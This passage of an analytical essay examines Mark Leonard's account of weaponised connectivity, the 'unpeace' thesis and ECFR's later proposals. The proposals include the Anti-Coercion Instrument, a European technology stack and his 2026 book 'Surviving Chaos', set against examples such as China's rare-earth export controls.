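Only the American empire, of the three, clearly fits Farrell and Newman's theory. The EU's power rests on access to its market, which Farrell and Newman treat as an older and more ordinary form of pressure. China also used access to its market against Lithuania. Leonard expects China to gain power from the railways, ports and cables it builds abroad as well, but Drezner gives a reason to doubt this. Private companies and non-profit organisations built much of the financial system and the internet, and other countries joined these networks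 without much suspicion. Countries are warier of networks that a government has visibly built for itself.

All other countries belong to what Leonard calls the "fourth world". They exploit gaps in the system and try not to be tied too closely to any of the three empires. India, for example, has complained of "data colonialism" and excluded Chinese internet companies from its market. When a member of the Chatham House audience asked whether Russia and India had been left out, Leonard replied that countries outside the big three can exercise power only tactically, while the three operate on the whole system. The distinction helps explain how Belarus could frighten Poland without controlling any hub. But the category is too broad to explain much about any of its members, since it includes Russia, India, Turkey and most of the world's population.

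Leonard also thinks the empires are becoming more alike. In Hayward's summary, all three are reacting to the dangers of connectivity. The United States is "decoupling" from China, China's policy of "dual circulation" is to rely more on demand at home while staying open to trade, and the EU seeks "strategic autonomy".

### Data, disinformation and AI

The United States has also worried about being watched. In 2017 the Chinese company ByteDance bought the American music app Musical.ly and used its subscribers to expand the video service TikTok. Drezner explains that American officials worried less about censorship on TikTok than about the possibility that the Chinese government might force ByteDance to hand over users' personal data. ByteDance repeatedly denied that it would. The same concern had already led officials to make the Chinese owners of the dating app Grindr sell it. Leonard told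 Camblin that such fears are why China is "not allowed to own TikTok or Grindr", although ByteDance still owned TikTok when he said it.

Drezner's larger point is that the United States has used networks as weapons far more often than others have used them against it.

Leonard also sees American and Chinese technology companies becoming more alike. Chinese platforms employ huge numbers of censors, and he told Camblin that Facebook was "doing exactly the same thing". On The China Project he compared American "surveillance capitalism", in which companies profit from tracking their users, with China's surveillance state, but said he was not claiming the two were morally equivalent. That qualification is necessary because Facebook's moderators mostly enforce the company's own policies, while Chinese platforms must answer to the state if they let through the wrong political post.

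Unlike the other weapons, disinformation needs no hub. Leonard writes that during the Black Lives Matter protests in the United States, the Russian-funded accounts run from Ghana and Nigeria called for violence against the "fascist police". Anyone can open such accounts, which makes them a natural weapon for the fourth world, but they depend on a platform whose owner can delete them.

Leonard says less about AI, which he treats mainly as one of the advanced industries in which American and Chinese companies compete with government backing. He does not describe AI models as hubs that a government could close, though the American government closed one in 2026.

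### Two recent tests

Rare earths are metals used in the magnets of electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. China refines most of the world's supply, including ore mined elsewhere. In April 2025, two days after Donald Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths and magnets containing them. Ford had to stop work at a Chicago factory for a week because it ran out of magnets.

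In October China went further and claimed authority over some goods made abroad, if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. This rule closely resembled the American one that had cut off Huawei's chip supply, and it supports Leonard's claim that the two countries copy each other. At the end of the month Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea. China suspended the October rules for a year, and the United States lowered some tariffs and suspended a new export restriction.

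The episode supports Leonard, who in 2021 named rare earths as a source of Chinese power. Farrell and Newman were right in 2019 that China controlled few important hubs, but the refineries turned out to be one. China had also built the licensing system it needed to use that hub, as Farrell and Newman's theory requires.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make the American AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A presidential order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, called the result a licensing system in practice.

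Users outside the United States lost the two models for nineteen days. This was probably more a nuisance than a disaster for anyone who could switch to another model. But the control was more complete than in Huawei's case, because Huawei could keep the open-source part of Android. A company that uses an AI model over the internet has nothing left when the model is withdrawn, unless it is an "open-weight" model, which users can download and run on their own computers.

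This was certainly gatekeeping, but less clearly weaponisation, because the immediate target was an American company and not a foreign rival. Either way, a customer in Germany or India would have lost access, and has the same reason to look for a supplier that Washington can't cut off.

### Does the power wear out?

That reaction is the main argument against relying on chokepoints. Farrell and Newman warned on Lawfare that if a government uses one too often, other states and businesses will resist or build their own networks. In the 2016 ECFR essay, Leonard had already noted that China was developing an alternative to SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments, and that Russia was building pipelines to Asia to depend less on European customers. By 2023 he thought companies were moving from "just-in-time" supply chains, which minimize costs, to "just-in-case" ones with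 spare suppliers.

Huawei's recovery and Europe's turn to other gas suppliers after Russia cut deliveries in 2022 both support the argument. Drezner gives an earlier example from 2010, when China withheld rare earths from Japan during a dispute. China seems to have got its way, but the episode weakened its power to coerce in the long run. Japan later invested in an Australian producer.

Yet fifteen years after that warning, China could still stop an American car factory by withholding magnets. Governments have also struggled to reduce their dependence on the dollar. Farrell and Newman's example of an alternative network was INSTEX, a channel that European governments created in 2019 to trade with Iran without using the American payment system. It completed one transaction before its owners closed it in 2023. Drezner described Russian, Chinese and European attempts to move away from the dollar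 as "fitful at best and feeble at worst".

He thinks a chokepoint lasts longest when a rival would need enormous fixed investment to replace it, or when each user stays because the others do. It is more fragile when a new invention could make it obsolete. By that standard, the dollar should be very durable. Rare-earth refining can be replaced, but slowly and at great expense. AI models are harder to judge because they are expensive to develop but customers can often switch between them quickly.

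A government can also control a chokepoint for years without achieving much. Drezner notes that financial sanctions under Trump's first administration did not win concessions from Iran or Venezuela, although the threat of penalties forced European companies to comply. He concludes that control of a network makes a government more likely to attempt coercion, but does not guarantee that it will work. Coercion can also go further than intended, as when American measures nearly bankrupted the Russian aluminium company Rusal and the Chinese telecoms company ZTE, an outcome the administration had neither expected nor wanted.

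The world would not necessarily be safer if connections stopped working as weapons. A country that has built its own payment system and found other suppliers is harder to coerce, but it also has less to lose from a conflict, as in Martin, Mayer and Thoenig's study of trade and war.

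## Leonard's remedies and ECFR's agenda

Leonard ends the 2021 book with a manifesto for "disarming connectivity". He models it on Cold War arms control, in which the United States and the Soviet Union remained enemies but agreed to limit their weapons. He does not want to cut the links that he blames for conflict, because he thinks their good and bad effects are too entangled to separate and that cutting the links would undo many of civilisation's biggest advances.

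Leonard takes his method from psychology. He found Pia Mellody's *Facing Codependence* in a Beijing bookshop, and its account of toxic but inescapable relationships reminded him of international politics. He told Chatham House that the world needs therapists to help countries live together, rather than architects to design a new order. His therapy has five steps.

### The five steps

The first step is to accept that there is a problem. Leonard thinks governments rely too much on national averages, which he calls "Esperanto economics" because they are remote from people's lives. His main example is again Britain's handling of migration from the EU, in which, he said, "we told the losers that they were winners". Migrants paid more in taxes than they received in benefits, and the health service depended on them. Free movement hardly changed average wages, but Leonard cites surveys in which pay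 fell significantly in some trades, such as construction.

As policy, this step means collecting figures by region and occupation and acting on them. Britain would have had to monitor house prices and low wages and also pay for school places. The Home Office's forecast of 13,000 was far too low, but Leonard exaggerates the error, because the forecast was for net arrivals per year and his 1.5 million built up over many years.

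The second step, setting healthy boundaries, is meant to make people feel safe enough to stay connected. In an essay based on the book, Leonard proposes trade deals that put democratic control ahead of frictionless trade, and legal routes for migrants combined with policies that raise wages. He also praises President Biden for requiring that goods bought by the federal government eventually have 75 per cent American-made content. But such boundaries can be trade barriers for other countries, and a European manufacturer that loses an American government contract may not see much difference between this "balanced protectionism" and economic warfare.

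The third step is to be realistic about control. Leonard gives up on one detailed set of rules for the whole world and imagines rules nested like Russian dolls. The outer doll would hold very few rules for every country, to prevent catastrophic war and climate change, while the inner dolls would hold the much longer rule-books of groups such as the EU. He took hope from the global minimum corporate tax, which was to cover 137 countries. Donald Trump withdrew American support for it on the first day of his second term, so even a broad agreement can depend on one election.

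Leonard calls the fourth step self-care, meaning looking after one's own society. He thinks most of the problems are internal, and warned at Chatham House that every EU country was one election away from illiberal majority rule. This is the vaguest step. The essay lists only four steps, without this one, and the obvious ways to help people who lose from globalisation already belong to the first two.

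The last step is to seek real consent. Leonard wants governments to stop making trade deals in secret and tech companies to be under democratic control. He recommends experiments like the people's assemblies in Iceland and Estonia. He also wants countries to be able to restrict trade and migration, so that voters don't feel they have to overturn everything to be heard. This would be a major change for EU members, because the single market requires them to accept free movement of workers.

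Little of this resembles arms control. Cold War treaties limited missiles, which had no civilian use and which inspectors could count. A payment system has everyday civilian uses, and inspectors can't tell whether a government will use it as a weapon. Apart from the rules in the outer doll, Leonard's steps would mainly reduce resentment within countries. That would help if he is right about what causes conflict, but a government with contented voters could still cut off a neighbour's gas.

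### European sovereignty

Leonard turns to the EU because he thinks European countries are too small to regain control alone. He told Chatham House that in its first decades, European integration was meant to tame sovereignty, which had filled the continent with cemeteries. Governments pooled their coal and steel, then their markets, and eventually their currencies. By 2021, Europe's problem was how to gain sovereignty in a world where China, America and companies like Google and Tencent were making the rules.

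Leonard and his colleagues use "European sovereignty" to mean Europeans' ability to make their own choices under such pressure. Leonard sees the EU as a platform that gives power back to its member states. It would make interdependence less risky at home by helping people who lose from the euro or free movement, and it would use its size abroad to reclaim control from other powers. He expects little from the United Nations or the World Trade Organization, which he regards as battlegrounds themselves, and more from the EU and other groups of like-minded countries.

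### Is the EU the best counterexample or the worst case?

Hans Kundnani called the EU "a kind of blind-spot" in Leonard's analysis. He complained that Leonard treated the EU as a passive victim of other countries' weapons, although sanctions are one of its main foreign-policy tools. He remembered that during his time at ECFR, people saw the sanctions on Iran as one of the EU's big successes. The EU also makes access to its market conditional on following its rules, though Europeans prefer to call this "conditionality" or "normative power".

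Kundnani's deeper objection was about the EU's own members, which have tied themselves together more closely than any other countries. Leonard had once described the EU to him as the "platonic form" of interdependence. If interdependence makes war less likely but produces other kinds of conflict, those conflicts should be especially intense within the EU. Kundnani thought the disputes within the eurozone fitted this prediction. He asked whether Europe was itself in a state of unpeace, and whether Leonard's conclusion meant that Europeans had to rethink the EU "in a big way".

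Leonard conceded that there was unpeace inside the EU, though he thought Europeans were dealing with it better than five or six years earlier. He called the EU "a failed project, in some ways" because it had lost the consent of the British. But he also thought it was the greatest attempt anyone had made to manage interdependence, because it redistributes money and considers the people who lose out.

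He also agreed that the EU uses links as weapons, and said it should be willing to. He gave enlargement as an example, because he thinks soft power usually has "some kind of hard edge" behind it. The danger is that each side escalates in response to the other, or that European rules provoke the backlash he calls the "anti-Brussels effect". When an audience member asked whether the EU had alienated Serbia and Turkey by stringing them along for too long, Leonard said yes.

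This answer only partly meets Kundnani's objection. He said that competition with continent-sized powers pushes Europeans towards bigger units, but that they also want smaller ones so that decisions are made closer to home, a wish he thought had helped to cause Brexit. A stronger EU might protect a Portuguese town from Chinese or American pressure and still leave its inhabitants feeling that strangers were running their lives. Leonard recognises this problem when he calls for real consent, but he doesn't solve it.

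Leonard therefore wants to disarm connectivity and to arm the EU. These aims can be compatible, as they were in the Cold War, when both superpowers kept missiles to deter each other while negotiating limits on them. But ECFR's later work on coercion and technology focuses much more on deterrence than on disarmament.

### The Power Atlas

In December 2021, three months after the book came out, ECFR published *The Power Atlas*, a collection of essays and maps. Leonard (2021) called it a "companion volume" that used data to show where power lay. The essays cover seven "terrains": economics, technology, climate, people, the military, health and culture. Leonard's introduction lists seven strategies from the book. A state can make others need it more than it needs them, control who joins a network, mine data, subvert other countries' systems, infiltrate their societies, write the rules, or make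 itself independent.

José Ignacio Torreblanca, the head of ECFR's Madrid office, wrote the essay on technology. His main figures date from 2019 to 2021:

| Measure | Shares |
|---|---|
| Market value of the 70 largest digital platforms | United States 68%, China 22% |
| Cloud computing market | United States and China together 75% |
| Revenue of factories that make chips for other companies | Taiwan 63%, South Korea 18%, China 6% |
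| Rare-earth mining | China 58%, United States 16% |

These figures are now out of date, and some were incomplete measures of power even then. The rare-earth figure covers mining, whereas China's power over foreign carmakers in 2025 came largely from refining and magnets. American companies went on to build the leading AI models, although Torreblanca had judged that China was ahead of the United States in AI. His assessment of Europe has held up better. He thought the EU had neither a market as dynamic as America's nor an industrial strategy to compensate, and he noted that it depended completely on American social networks.

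### Influence or shared origins?

The *Atlas* builds on *The Age of Unpeace*, since Leonard names the book and reproduces its list of strategies. His ECFR podcast series "Therapy for internationalists" also builds on it, and he and his guests went through the five steps there. In both, Leonard is spreading his own ideas, which doesn't show that other people took them up. Even in the *Atlas*, Jonathan Hackenbroich's essay on economics credits Farrell and Newman with revealing how governments coerce others through hubs. Kelly Greenhill, who co-wrote the essay on people, had already contributed her research on migration as a weapon to the 2016 collection.

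Much of ECFR's work on sovereignty and technology is older than the book. Leonard told Chatham House that he had worked on European sovereignty more than anything else for the previous five years. He and Jeremy Shapiro, ECFR's research director, published *Strategic Sovereignty* in 2019, and he says the *Atlas* came out of intellectual work with Shapiro. Ulrike Franke and Torreblanca's *Geo-tech Politics*, about technology and European power, appeared in July 2021, two months before the book.

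Later papers continued in the same direction. In 2022 Julian Ringhof and Torreblanca asked how the EU could become a global player in technology, and in 2024 Torreblanca and Giorgos Verdi proposed a digital "grand strategy" in *Control-Alt-Deliver*. All these writers were colleagues, so their shared vocabulary is unsurprising. The book and the papers seem to come from their long-running discussions more than from each other.

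The Anti-Coercion Instrument is a law that lets the EU respond to economic pressure with measures such as counter-tariffs. Hackenbroich called for one in the *Atlas*, but he also wrote that the European Commission would soon propose it. The Commission had promised a proposal in February 2021, before Leonard's book came out, so the book can't have been its origin. ECFR had published proposals against economic coercion in 2020 and may have contributed to the debate, but showing that it did would require testimony from officials or an EU document that cites its work.

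### Playing cards with Trump

The instrument came into force in December 2023. Fifteen months later, as Trump threatened tariffs, Gehrke (2025), in *Brussels hold'em*, listed the "cards" that Europe could play against the United States, including trade, digital services, critical technology and finance. He scored each option from 1 to 10 for the damage it might do to Europeans themselves. He wanted the EU to appoint an "economic deterrence tsar" and to be able to trigger the instrument within, for example, 72 hours. Triggering it at the time required two qualified-majority votes and long consultations.

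Gehrke also wanted to widen the legal definition of coercion to include digital sabotage, cyber attacks on individual companies and attempts to destabilise a country's politics, which would bring it close to Leonard's idea of unpeace. His phrase "mutual asymmetric dependency" plays on the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, as Leonard's "Mutually Assured Disruption" had in 2016. Gehrke was not citing Leonard, but the two men did exchange ideas, since Leonard interviewed Gehrke and Torreblanca about the paper for ECFR's *Europe vs. Trump*.

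The EU did not use its leverage. ECFR's *What went wrong in Europe's trade gamble with Trump* blamed the lack of a plan and disunity among member states, and argued that the EU should have retaliated immediately. The German Marshall Fund's *Watching China in Europe* reported in September 2025 that the Anti-Coercion Instrument was still "gathering dust". The simpler reason it gave was that Europe could not risk a trade fight with the country that defends it.

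That explanation exposes a weakness in the card-playing approach. Gehrke deliberately left most military and security cooperation out of his list, but Washington could still use it against Europe. A country can have strong leverage in trade and still lose because it depends on its opponent for something more important. ECFR's *Beijing hold'em* applies the same approach to China, where Europe doesn't have this problem, and again criticizes the EU for failing to use timely and credible deterrence.

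### A European technology "stack"

In late 2025 Verdi wrote ECFR's *Get over your X*, which opens by imagining that in November 2026 Trump gives himself the power to shut off American cloud services, AI applications and military software to foreign users. Verdi doubted that Europe could retaliate, given its military dependence on the US, so he wanted it to rely less on American technology.

Verdi took up an existing proposal for a "EuroStack", a layered set of European technologies in which, for example, AI models depend on cloud computing and cloud computing depends on chips. He wanted to begin with space, chips, cloud computing and AI, the layers where he considered Europe weakest and most exposed. Three American companies provided 70 per cent of Europe's cloud infrastructure, and European companies' share had fallen from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2025. Mistral, the leading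 European developer of AI models, had about 2 per cent of the world market for large language models.

Under Verdi's proposal, defence and public administration would use European cloud providers, while farming and tourism could keep using American ones. The EU would raise its share of the world's AI computing power to 5 per cent within five years and 10 per cent within ten, and would specialise in open-source models, which others can adapt. This is Leonard's "independence-seeking" strategy, but Verdi credits Farrell and Newman, not Leonard, with bringing the EuroStack into international relations.

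Part of the scenario came closer to reality in June 2026, when Washington made Anthropic withdraw two AI models. But meeting Verdi's computing goal alone would not have given Europeans a substitute, because they would also have needed a comparable model to run.

The Commission has since presented a "tech sovereignty" package. According to CEPA, a think-tank in Washington, officials are also seeking European alternatives to 100 services they have identified. American technology groups called the plan protectionist and warned that it would leave Europe with second-rate technology, while EuroStack's supporters found it too timid. Torreblanca's *Power, Geopolitics, Sovereignty and Technology* (2026), a paper for a Spanish defence ministry institute, still described the EU as strong in regulation but dependent on America and China for critical technologies.

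### "Surviving Chaos"

Leonard's next book, *Surviving Chaos*, came out in April 2026. Leonard (2026) describes an age of "un-order", in which countries do not agree on the rules or even on what order means. He divides political leaders into architects, who try to build a stable system, and artisans, who improvise and adapt. In the publisher's summary, reproduced in Progressive Geographies' *Mark Leonard, Surviving Chaos* (2026), China is the artisan, while Europe and the West cling to the architects' certainties.

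Four forces drive the disruption: capital, climate, chips and civilisation. Climate is Leonard's clearest example of how quickly positions change. He told Feltri (2026), in *Mark Leonard*, that ten or fifteen years ago Europeans saw themselves as the climate superpower and were the main providers of solar technology, but that climate change is now "a Chinese story". Capital matters because subsidies and a closed home market help Chinese companies produce far more than China can use. America has shut them out, so their goods are heading for Europe.

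The new book keeps a good deal of the 2021 argument. Leonard had already rejected architects then, and the artisan in effect replaces the therapist. He still thinks that connections bring both power and vulnerability, and the title of the last chapter before the conclusion, "Adaptation, Not Control", recalls his third step. But connectivity is no longer the main cause of conflict in his account. It gets one chapter of six, "The Power of Connections", and is now one cause alongside the four forces.

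His advice has changed more. In 2021 he hoped that rules and norms could make connectivity less harmful. In the interview with Feltri, he recommended that Europeans learn from China, which carefully manages its own dependencies and makes other countries more dependent on it. This is much closer to his 2016 account of how states gain power than to his 2021 hope. It also can't work for everyone, since two countries can't both be the less dependent one.

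The early reception has been friendly. In *Danger Ahead*, Attia (2026) reviewed the book alongside another for the magazine *Liberal Currents* and found "some valuable analysis and advice" for liberal policymakers in the two. Monocle used the book to ask who could stop great powers that regard rules as a nuisance. According to ECFR's *Surviving chaos*, the panel at the London launch included Ivan Krastev, who has been writing with Leonard for more than a decade. In a podcast interview, *How to Lean into Disruptive Change?* (Laczó), Leonard set out an "artisanal code" for Europe.

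Feltri raised the most obvious objection, that the Chinese government likes to control everything and hates surprises. Leonard agreed that China's leaders have little interest in dissent, but said the country's economic model since Deng Xiaoping has been to try many things and keep what works, or to cross the river "by feeling for stones". This describes the early reforms well, but is less convincing for the China he warned about in the same interview, which is using subsidies and a closed market to take over entire industries, and seems to be following a plan.
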